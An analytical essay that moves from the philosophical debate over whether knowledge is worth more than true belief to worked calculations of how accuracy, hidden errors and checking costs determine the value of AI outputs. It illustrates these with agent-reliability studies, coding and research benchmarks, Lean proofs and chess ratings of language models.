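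Zagzebski thinks the problem goes beyond reliability. Even if the espresso machine were valuable for some other reason, or deserved credit for the espresso, the coffee would taste the same. She concludes that a person's belief cannot be related to them as coffee is to a machine, and must be more like an act, which can be better or worse because of its motive. She proposes that a true belief gains value when it comes from a love of truth. Goldman and Olsson object that a dog can know where it buried a bone without any love of truth. Their example counts against requiring that motive for knowledge, but it does not weaken the espresso analogy.

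A better objection to the analogy is that an object's history sometimes affects its value. The standard example in this literature is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which is worth more than an exact copy. People who pay more for the dress care about its connection with her, and someone could care about the origin of a cup of coffee in the same way. But the example gives someone who only wants good coffee, or correct directions to Larissa, no reason to care where they came from.

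### A reliable source is likely to be right again

Goldman and Olsson reply that the reliable machine, though it does not improve today's cup, makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good too. Olsson explains that this reply can grant both premises of the swamping argument and still deny the conclusion. The belief itself is worth no more for coming from a reliable source. The believer's whole situation is worth more, because it makes further true beliefs more likely. Joachim Horvath, a critic of the reply, puts its central claim as an inequality:

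P(F | SKp) > P(F | SBTp)

Here SKp means that a person S knows some fact p, SBTp means that S merely has a true belief that p, and F means that S will have further true beliefs of a similar kind. The inequality compares the probability of F when S knows p with its probability when S merely has a true belief that p.

Goldman and Olsson's example is a driver who is going to Larissa and relies on a navigation system at two forks in the road. Suppose that system A is right 95% of the time and system B 55% of the time, that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, and that both systems gave the correct direction at the first fork. If A counts as reliable and B does not, a driver who believed A knew which way to turn, while a driver who believed B only had a true belief. The probability that the driver will also have a true belief at the second fork is 0.95 with A and 0.55 with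 B.

The gap grows with the length of the journey. In Olsson's version with three junctions, a driver who has passed the first still needs two more correct directions. The probability of getting both is 0.95², or about 90%, with system A and 0.55², or about 30%, with system B. If the driver needs ten more, the probabilities are about 60% and 0.25%.

This reply does not count the same value twice. Goldman and Olsson compare having $1,000 with having $1,000 and a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning another $1,000. The ticket adds value because the second $1,000 is different money from the first, but a bank certificate for a lump of gold adds nothing to the value of the gold. The direction at the second fork is separate from the direction at the first, so a better chance of getting it right adds value.

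The size of the gain depends on four conditions. Similar problems must come up again, the same method must be available when they do, the person must tend to reuse a method that has caused no trouble, and the method must stay reliable on similar problems. Goldman and Olsson accept that these conditions sometimes fail, but think it is enough that they normally hold, just as "birds fly" is a fair generalization even though a bird covered in oil can't. *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem* (Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues, 2023) returns to the argument.

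Suppose a user has ten more questions like today's and an 80% chance of asking the same system each one. On average, the system will answer eight of them, and A will get 7.6 right compared with 4.4 for B. If the user never uses the system again, A has no advantage over B.

Dutant describes a dying man who wonders whether his son ever loved him. It seems better for the man to learn the truth from a reliable witness than to believe the same truth because a well-meaning friend guessed it. He will have no further questions, so the chance of more true beliefs later cannot explain why. Goldman and Olsson could treat the case as one of their exceptions, but they would then need another explanation of why the reliable witness still seems preferable.

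Dutant's other objection is that the reply confuses a sign of something good with a means to it. If a drug usually causes vomiting, vomiting is a sign that a patient took the drug, but it is not a way of taking it. Similarly, getting a correct answer from a reliable source is a sign that one has a reliable source, but it is the source that produces further correct answers.

Olsson accepts that knowledge is not a means to future true beliefs in this sense, but argues that signs can have a value of their own. For example, good results from a medical test are good in a way, although they do not make the patient healthy. That is true, but a healthy patient who never took the test is just as healthy. The results are useful mainly because they help the patient decide what to do next. Similarly, learning that today's direction came from system A gives a driver a good reason to keep using A, but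 it does not make the direction itself any better.

Horvath also objects that most people have several ways of finding things out. If someone who saw that it was raining had made a lucky guess instead, their eyesight would have been just as good, and they would have been just as likely to form true beliefs tomorrow. Similarly, if a driver has both navigation systems, using B this morning does no harm this afternoon unless the driver keeps using it. Olsson relies on people's tendency to reuse a method when he answers a related objection, that having a reliable method available would be as good as having used it. So the inequality is most plausible for people who stick with the source they used last.

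Goldman and Olsson also offer a psychological explanation, which Goldman prefers. People first value reliable methods because they usually lead to the truth, then come to value them for their own sake, as they do with good motives. This doesn't happen with everything useful. Goldman and Olsson agree that relief from a headache is no better when it comes from an aspirin than when it comes by itself. Dutant objects that their explanation shows why people value knowledge more than true belief, but not that they are right to do so. The objection succeeds unless valuing something for its own sake is enough to make it valuable.

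### Success through skill

A different reply, from Sosa's *Knowing full well* (2009), compares beliefs to shots at a target. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, as when a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another gust happens to blow it back. Sosa calls this a lesser shot than one that hits the target through skill alone. A belief aims at truth as a shot aims at a target, and in Sosa's view knowledge is apt belief, which makes knowing a better performance than being right by luck.

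A better performance is not always more valuable, as Sosa's own examples show. A man draws a circle in the sand, steps well back and hits it with a bullet. The shot may be excellent, but it is worth little to anyone. Another man, shooting in self-defence, aims at the attacker's head and hits the shoulder. His shot is poor but worth far more, because it stops the attack. In an interview with Marshall (2016), *The Virtue Epistemologists*, Sosa leaves open what value a skilful shot has outside archery, and says that a hunter's shot can be excellent as a shot and still be a horrible murder.

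In the same interview, Sosa quotes Aristotle's remark that a person can produce something grammatical by chance or under someone else's supervision, but is proficient in grammar only if it comes from their own knowledge. The proficient speaker deserves more credit, even if all three produce the same sentence. Sosa's idea of a performance also covers things that are not agents, such as thermostats and bridges. A thermostat performs well when it turns on the heating at the right moment, but a room warmed to the same temperature by the sun is just as comfortable.

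Pritchard (2009), in *Apt performance and epistemic value*, agrees with Sosa that success through ability is valuable for its own sake. He compares it to the first book from the first printing press, which is worth more than an exact replica because of how it came into being. That kind of value matters most where people care who did something and how. But Pritchard denies that knowledge is the same thing as success through ability.

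Pritchard's main example is an archer who picks a target at random, unaware that force fields protect all the other targets on the range. Her skilful hit is an achievement, even though she could easily have failed. In another case, a woman looks at the only real barn in a district of fakes. Her eyesight is good and she correctly believes that she is looking at a barn, but Pritchard says she does not know it, because she could so easily have been wrong. Sosa is willing to say that she does know, at a basic level.

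Pritchard's other example is a traveller who asks the first adult she meets for directions and gets accurate ones. She now knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the person who told her. If he is right about these cases, the special value of skilled success cannot explain why knowledge in general is better than true belief. The archer's case also shows that skill alone does not make a source dependable, since anyone who relied on her to hit another target on that range would be disappointed.

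Dutant doubts that skill adds value even to the success. If rain happens to clean a dirty terrace, the owner has no reason to regret not having washed it. Dutant suggests that people admire a skilful catch in sport because it indicates a good player, and they value good players at least as much as good results. If so, they partly admire the prospect of more good catches.

### The view that there is no extra value

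There may be no difference in value to explain. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief, in which case it cannot be worth more than true belief. Few philosophers have accepted his definition, but Goldman and Olsson think that people sometimes use the word "knowledge" in this weak sense. For example, when we count how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we include everyone who has the information, however they got it.

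Dutant grants that knowledge is more than true belief but denies that it is better. He thinks people confuse a thing's value with its expected value. In an example he takes from the philosopher Christian Piller, someone chooses between a bundle of 100 lottery tickets and a bundle of 10, knowing only that one of the bundles contains the winning ticket. It is rational to take the bigger bundle, even if the winning ticket turns out to be in the smaller one. But the bigger bundle is then worthless, and the chooser would have no reason to want it after learning where the winning ticket was.

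If a correct direction from either navigation system is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then A's direction has an expected value of 0.95 and B's 0.55 before anyone knows whether they are right. Once the driver learns that both were right, each is worth 1, so there is no longer a reason to prefer A's direction, even though A is still the better system.

Dutant's full account defines rational expectation by what a person knows, not by what they believe. A woman who has read a good weather report has a reason to expect rain. A man who has read tea leaves may feel equally sure, but in Dutant's sense he only appears to have a reason. If it rains, both were right, but only she had good reason to rely on her belief. Someone who thinks rationality depends on beliefs alone will reject this part of the account. The calculation with the navigation systems uses only their success rates, so it does not depend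 on this part.

Greco (2021), in *The value of knowledge*, reports Pritchard's view that anyone who calls the special value of knowledge illusory has to explain the illusion. Dutant has a plausible explanation. In ordinary life, people hardly ever compare two answers they already know to be correct. They have to decide which answer to trust, and for that purpose the one from the better source is preferable. They then carry this preference over to philosophical examples that stipulate that both answers are true. This also fits the case of the dying man, who has good reason to prefer the reliable witness because he cannot check what he hears. Dutant argues that since his account already explains why people should prefer knowledge, those who think it is also better need to give a further reason. He does not claim to have refuted the other replies. Dutant (2013), in *In Defence of Swamping*,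 again concludes that the greater value of knowledge is only apparent.

### One correct answer and a source to use again

If someone wants a single answer, already knows that it is correct and will not use the source again, the answer is worth no more to them from an able source than from a lucky one, unless they also value the achievement itself. The espresso analogy holds in this case.

But people seldom know in advance that an answer is correct, because if they did, they would have little need to ask. Until they find out, they should expect an answer from a more reliable source to be worth more. The difference can be larger when errors go undetected or answers take effort to check.

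Someone who will use a source repeatedly should care more about its reliability than about today's result. Suppose system A is right 95% of the time and system B 55%, but today A is wrong and B is right. If each correct answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, the expected total after n further questions is 0.95n for A and 1 + 0.55n for B. B still leads after two further questions, by 2.1 to 1.9, but A leads after three, by 2.85 to 2.65. The user should take B's answer today, but if they can keep only one system and have three or more similar questions to come, they would do better to keep A.

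This assumes that the user knows how reliable each system is. If they have one of the two but don't know which, and start from even odds, a single correct answer raises the probability that it is A to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55), or about 63%. Ten correct answers in a row raise it to more than 99%, if the answers are independent. Even then, the user can expect 95% accuracy only on questions of the same kind.

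## How hidden errors and checking reduce value

Two navigation systems can be right equally often but differ a good deal in value. Suppose one warns the driver whenever it has lost its position, so the driver knows when to look at a map, while the other gives every direction in the same way, so the driver discovers a mistake only after following it. An accuracy figure such as 98% doesn't capture this difference. To account for it, we also need to know how much a right output is worth, how much harm an unnoticed error does, and how much time, money or skill it takes to check whether an output is correct.

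### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems are each right 98% of the time. The user gains 10 from a right output, loses 200 from an unnoticed error, and loses 6 from checking an output. For now, assume that a check always finds any error, and that the user then throws the output away and loses only the 6 from checking.

The first system's errors look exactly like its right outputs. A user who never checks gets, on average,

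0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 per task.

A user who checks everything avoids the losses but pays for a check every time:

0.98 × 10 − 6 = 3.8 per task.

The second system flags every one of its wrong outputs and none of its right ones, so the user checks only the flagged outputs:

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 6 = 9.68 per task.

The second system is therefore worth about two thirds more than the first, although it makes as many mistakes. A system that flagged all its errors would be worth 5.84 per task, slightly more than the first, even if it were right only 74% of the time.

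An imperfect warning also helps, and no real system flags its errors perfectly. If a system flags half its errors and also 5% of its correct outputs, it is worth about 7.45 per task. The warning is worth using until the system flags about a third of its correct outputs.

### When checking pays

With the first system, each check costs 6 and prevents an average loss of only 0.02 × 200 = 4, so the user does better to put up with an occasional error. Checking everything pays only if an unnoticed error costs more than 300, because 0.02 × 300 = 6. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are right, c the checking cost and L the cost of an unnoticed error, checking everything pays when

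(1 − p) × L > c.

If a check finds only 80% of the errors, the threshold in this example rises from 300 to 375.

A system that is right 98% of the time can still have negative value. Suppose that a correct answer adds 10 units of value, an unnoticed error removes 1,000, and a check that catches every error removes 12. The average value per task is then −10.2 without checking and −2.2 with it, so the user would be better off doing the work another way. This can easily happen with summaries of long documents, since a thorough check may mean reading the whole document, which is the work the user hoped to avoid.

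More accurate systems also give people less reason to check. If the first system improved from 98% to 99.5% accuracy, checking everything would be worthwhile only when an error cost more than 1,200. A sensible user would then stop checking in many cases and would miss the remaining errors there.

### Twenty steps in a row

Many AI systems now work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps such as searching the web, running programs and editing files. If each step is right 98% of the time and one wrong step ruins the result, a 20-step job comes out right about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and a 100-step job about 13% of the time. For the 20-step job to come out right 98% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

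A check that was a waste of money on a single step can be necessary for the whole job. Suppose the finished job is worth 10, a wrong result costs 200 if nobody notices, and one check at the end costs 6. The job is then worth about −60 on average without the check and about 0.7 with it.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Both assumptions can fail. If every step goes wrong in 2% of jobs and no step goes wrong in the rest, each step is still right 98% of the time, but 98% of the jobs are also completely right. An agent that writes a faulty program will also often see an error message and fix the fault. The 67% therefore illustrates how errors add up, but finding out how a particular agent does on long jobs requires testing it on long jobs.

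### What a polished appearance is worth as evidence

People who don't check an output usually judge it by its apparent success, meaning whatever a user or grader would take for success based on what they can see. They should trust apparent success less the more often wrong work looks right.

Suppose that a system produces 1,000 pieces of work and 700 are right. Of the right ones, 95%, or 665, also look right. If 20% of the 300 wrong ones look right, that adds another 60. A piece that looks right is then right with probability

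665 / (665 + 60) ≈ 92%.

Now suppose that the system becomes better at presentation, so that 90% of its wrong work looks right. There are now 270 convincing failures, and the probability falls to

665 / (665 + 270) ≈ 71%.

That is hardly more than the 70% the user could have assumed without looking. The system has made no more mistakes than before, but a user who glances at the output now catches only 30 of them, down from 240.

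The same effect can hide real progress. If the more polished system also improved from 70% to 85% accuracy, work that looked right would be right about 86% of the time. This is still less than 92%, so a user who trusted work that looked right would be wrong more often with the better system.

Better-presented work can contain weaker analysis. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an evaluation called AA-Briefcase, which gives models projects designed to take several weeks, with thousands of source files, and scores analysis and presentation separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored well above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on analysis but below it on presentation. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol still had the highest presentation score of any model. Someone choosing between the two models' reports by appearance would probably have picked the one with the weaker analysis.

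### Whether an agent succeeds every time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of how predictably agents fail. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as browsing the web and handling files. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates a customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit found mistakes in the other 24. Every agent attempted every task five times.

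One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Consider two agents with an accuracy of 80%. One always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds on four attempts out of five at every task, and its consistency is 0.36. A user of the first agent can learn which tasks to keep away from it, but a user of the second can't.

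Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of tackling a task.

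Inconsistency is sometimes the lesser fault. If the attempts are independent and the answers are easy to compare, running the second agent five times and taking the majority answer will give the right result about 94% of the time. Repetition doesn't help the first agent, because it fails the same tasks every time. But majority voting works only when the attempts have no lasting effects, so it wouldn't work for a customer service agent that issues a refund on each attempt.

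The researchers also asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was. They then measured calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, which is how often a success gets higher confidence than a failure. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user choose which outputs to check. The second system in the model was worth 9.68 because of discrimination. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

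The agents coped well when the researchers deliberately made their tools fail, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. So a user who has seen an agent correctly handle a request to "cancel my subscription" has less evidence than it seems about how it will handle a request to "end my plan".

These results come from two sets of tasks, each run with only one software setup connecting the models to their tools. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The advice to test repeatedly does not depend on the particular scores, and others have adopted it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, minimum results set before testing begins, and a separate figure for each measure instead of one combined score. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) gives a good reason to look beyond an average: of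 two systems with the same mean score, one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The failures on trivial tasks may well do more damage, since people seldom check work they consider easy.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

The simplest way for a system to flag a likely error is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, out of all those it did not get right. Artificial Analysis reports that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

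Suppose two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right. Of the other 40, the first answers 92% wrongly and declines the rest. That makes about 37 wrong answers and three declines, so 62% of the answers it gives are right. The second answers only 51% of the 40 wrongly, which makes about 20 wrong answers and 20 declines, so 75% of the answers it gives are right.

The 92% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol leaves out every question the model got right, so it does not mean that the model was wrong 92% of the time. A model that answered 998 of 1,000 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the other two would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate describes what happens when a model lacks the answer. To work out how often a user will meet a false statement, one also needs the model's accuracy.

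### Software that passes its tests

Programmers have long used automated tests to check code with little effort. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to score AI systems on 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. In a real project, tests are only part of the process, because the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, decide whether to accept a change.

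METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares passing the benchmark's tests with being good enough for a project to accept. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. To allow for differences of opinion, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

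Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when the automated tests did. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, which makes the code take longer to read or alter later. Those flaws are not errors in the sense of the model above, so the result does not show that half of the code that passed the tests was faulty.

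The comparison is also partly unfair to the models because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the change. METR points this out and does not claim that the models were unable to produce acceptable code. However, the maintainers disregarded the lack of new tests, which they would usually require, and this favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

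Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test can fail a different solution that is just as good. METR looked for this in 27 problems where AI changes had failed the tests, and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change.

More recent evidence supports this, though it covers different work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models named in the title, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. But a model that falls short of that standard can still save an employee time, and one research group's tasks are not typical of office work.

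### Workslop

In the model, the same person does the checking and suffers from the error. In an office these are often different people. An employee who passes on an AI-written report without reading it saves the time it takes to check, and the colleague who receives the report has to check it instead.

Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, call such material "workslop". MacLellan (2025), writing in Fortune, quotes their definition of it as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but does little to advance the task. The evidence comes from an online survey of full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and dealing with each case took two hours on average. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting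 team morale, study finds* adds that respondents estimated that 15.4% of everything they received at work was workslop. 404 Media's *AI 'Workslop' Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that recipients came to think of the senders as less creative, capable and reliable.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop, since 4,000 × 12 × $186 is about $8.9 million. Averaged across all employees, the cost is about $74 a month each.

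All these numbers are people's own estimates. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* says more cautiously that 40% of employees believe they have received workslop. It gives the number of respondents as 1,004, but BetterUp elsewhere gives it as 1,150. Recipients often had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) quotes the researchers' description of a reader who is first confused, then frustrated, and then begins to wonder whether AI wrote the document. Good AI-written work would not have aroused this suspicion. The published figures don't compare the two hours with the time AI saved the senders, or with the time people lose to bad reports written by humans. BetterUp also recommends its own product as the remedy.

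The survey also misses the case that reduces value most in the model, a polished report with an undetected error. People can report only the poor work they noticed, so nobody would count that report as workslop.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs are the opposite case, because software can check them completely with little effort. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to follow. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

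The kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from. The theorem is equally well established whether a mathematician found the proof after years of thought or a language model found it on the thousandth attempt. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need to settle whether the model understood the mathematics.

With a check like this, even a very unreliable system can be valuable. Suppose a system's attempts are independent, only 1% of them produce a valid proof, and Lean rejects the rest. The chance of at least one valid proof is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. If a valid proof is worth 10 and each attempt costs 0.05 including the check, a valid proof costs 5 on average. This system is therefore worth running, unlike the one in the earlier example that was right 98% of the time.

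When few attempts succeed, trying repeatedly until one passes a check is reliable only if the check is almost perfect. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the check accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones pass, so only 17% of the accepted results are right. Ordinary software tests carry this risk because they try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof about a program can cover all of them.

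Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. Lean's definitions sometimes differ from everyday usage. For example, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who overlooks this can end up with a valid proof of a different theorem from the one they intended. Lean also lets users assume a statement without proof, so a reader should also look at the list of assumptions, which Lean can print. Both checks are usually far shorter than checking the proof, because a statement that fits on a page may need a proof of many thousands of lines. The kernel could also have a fault, but it is small, and people can run a second, independently written checker on the same proof.

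### Research proposals

No program can check whether a proposed research project is a good idea. The best available test is the opinion of experienced researchers, and they disagree a great deal.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well language models match researchers' opinions of proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident in both scores, which were at least two points apart. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

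The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. A model that guessed would average 50%, and with only 92 pairs, it would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. The true range is wider because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Fable 5 may have had some ability to judge the proposals, but the evidence is slight, and every other model tested scored within the range expected from guessing.

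The models went wrong partly because they paid attention to the wrong feature. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to disregard how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still tended to prefer the proposal that answered it better. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. It is easier to see from a proposal's text whether it answers the question than whether the project would teach anyone something. Swapping the order of the two proposals also shifted the models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

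The experts' 77% is inflated because it covers only pairs that one researcher was sure about. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. Some disagreements came from misreading, but many came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave or different views of what makes a project important. If two checks agree only about half the time, doing one achieves little, however much the user could lose from a bad choice.

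A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. The ten-minute figure is correct, since the schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for 15 proposals. More time might well have raised both scores, and might also have changed some of the labels the models had to match.

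Models do much better when an experiment can show whether they are right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight fixed problems in AI research. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the results to plan the next one, up to a limit on computing time. Models were scored on how little computing they needed to match the best human attempt at the same problem; 24 experts took part. The best human attempts used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to match them (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

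The two results are compatible. In *TasteVal* the problem is given and a bad idea soon produces a bad score, so the model can drop it, whereas in *TASTE* the model has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. The availability of a check is probably not the only reason for the gap, because the benchmarks also tested different models on different problems. Still, a similar pattern appears in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

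One way to check research ideas is to compare them with what researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the specific approaches. This method avoids relying on the opinions of a few raters, but it measures how well a model predicts its field, so a proposal better than anything published in 2026 would have scored badly.

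## Chess: rules, strength and hidden failures

Chess moves can be judged much more firmly than research proposals. A short program can check whether a move is legal, and a modern chess engine can rate its quality with very few errors. A tester can therefore test separately whether a system follows the rules and whether it plays well. Some systems do only one of these reliably. A program that picks legal moves at random never breaks a rule but plays terribly. A language model can find an excellent move and, a few turns later, choose an illegal one that leaves its own king in check.

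Engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. To turn this into something easier to interpret, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, use a formula from the chess website Lichess. In a simpler form, a player who is c centipawns ahead has winning chances of

100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) per cent.

A player one pawn ahead has winning chances of about 59%, and a player three pawns ahead, roughly the value of a knight, has about 75%. Giving away a knight in an equal position therefore lowers a player's winning chances by about 25 percentage points. Kolasani and colleagues, following Lichess, call a drop of at least 20 points a mistake and a drop of at least 30 a blunder.

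### From illegal moves to playable chess

Early chatbots could often start a game well, because the web is full of recorded openings, but they made illegal moves once the positions became unfamiliar. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* tested several models on the same 1,000 puzzles in spring 2024. Claude 3 Opus answered 46.4% of them with an illegal move. GPT-4o solved half the puzzles but still gave an illegal move in 12.7%. In *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, Saplin concluded that such models could make moves but "cannot actually play chess".

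An older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was puzzlingly better at chess than newer chat models. Willison (2024) reports a theory from the blogger Dynomight that the chat format may have hurt the newer models' play. The older model simply continued a text, such as a game record, whereas the others were designed for conversation. When Dynomight added three examples of positions with legal moves to the prompts, among other changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as the older model. Some of the poor play in that period was therefore due to how people prompted the models.

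In the summer of 2025, The Spectator reported that most games between chatbots now ended in checkmate rather than disqualification, although it still called the quality of play "woeful". Almost every game began with the Sicilian defence, presumably because people write about it so much.

*LLM Chess*, a December 2025 paper by Kolasani and colleagues, tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves. Models without special training in reasoning won only 0.7% of their games on average, and lost 71.9% through what the researchers call instruction errors, such as repeatedly choosing an invalid action or never submitting a move. Reasoning models won 45.4% and lost 24.4% through instruction errors. Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 games. An instruction error is not necessarily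 a failure at chess, since a model can choose a good move and submit it in the wrong format.

The strongest models then played an engine with adjustable strength. o3, at its low setting, reached a rating of 758 on a scale that approximates chess.com ratings, only slightly above that site's average. In September 2025, Saplin added a note to *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that a newer model, GPT-5, could "play reasonable chess" and beat an average chess.com player.

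Academic papers have lagged behind the models. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues), published in July 2026, found that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, but several newer models now have higher ratings than it does.

### How strong language models are now

Chess ratings usually follow the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player rated R should score on average

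1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

per game against a player rated R′, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so each rating list has to fix its scale by some outside standard. A rating from one list means little on another.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how large the differences can be. One 2026 list gives it 2201, another 2178 and a third 1149.

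The first of these ratings comes from *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), published in October. Each model played 32 games against eight chess programs, which the researchers had placed on the Lichess scale. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071, and the researchers' own system, Queen, which contains a specialised chess network, was rated 2697. They give 2730 as the median Lichess blitz (fast chess) rating of grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

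These estimates are rough. By the standard formula, which ignores draws, 32 games leave a 95% margin of about 120 points either way if every opponent is as strong as the model, and a wider margin if opponents vary in strength. Queen's lead over the ordinary language models is much too large to be due to chance, but the 130 points between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol and the 33 between Queen and the median grandmaster could be.

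For newer models, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has the most results, with estimated ratings on the Lichess scale for slow games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its high setting, has a rating of 1996 after 61 games. The site converts this to about 1763 on the international federation's scale, the level of a decent club player. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a rating of 1867 after only 11 games, with a 95% range of 1637 to 2098, so these results don't show which of the two is better. The highest-rated language model is a version of Google's Gemini 4, at 2243 after 13 games.

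GPT-5.6 Sol is rated only 1587 on this list, almost 500 points lower than Bhaskar and colleagues rated it. A difference in scale cannot be the main reason, because Gemini 3.1 Pro gets nearly the same rating from both. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap, since the site's 95% range for GPT-5.6 Sol ends at 1758. Something in how the two tests present the game probably suits one model better than the other, much as the chat format once held back GPT-4o. A single Elo figure works for an engine, which always receives the position in the same form, but a language model's rating depends on both the model and the test.

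*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, rated models only against one another. It had leading models of February 2026 play 40 games per pair and set the weakest model's rating at 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325, while GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. Positions were usually level after the opening, and the stronger models pulled ahead later. To test whether memorised openings explained the ranking, the researchers reran the tournament from 20 popular openings, and the order hardly changed.

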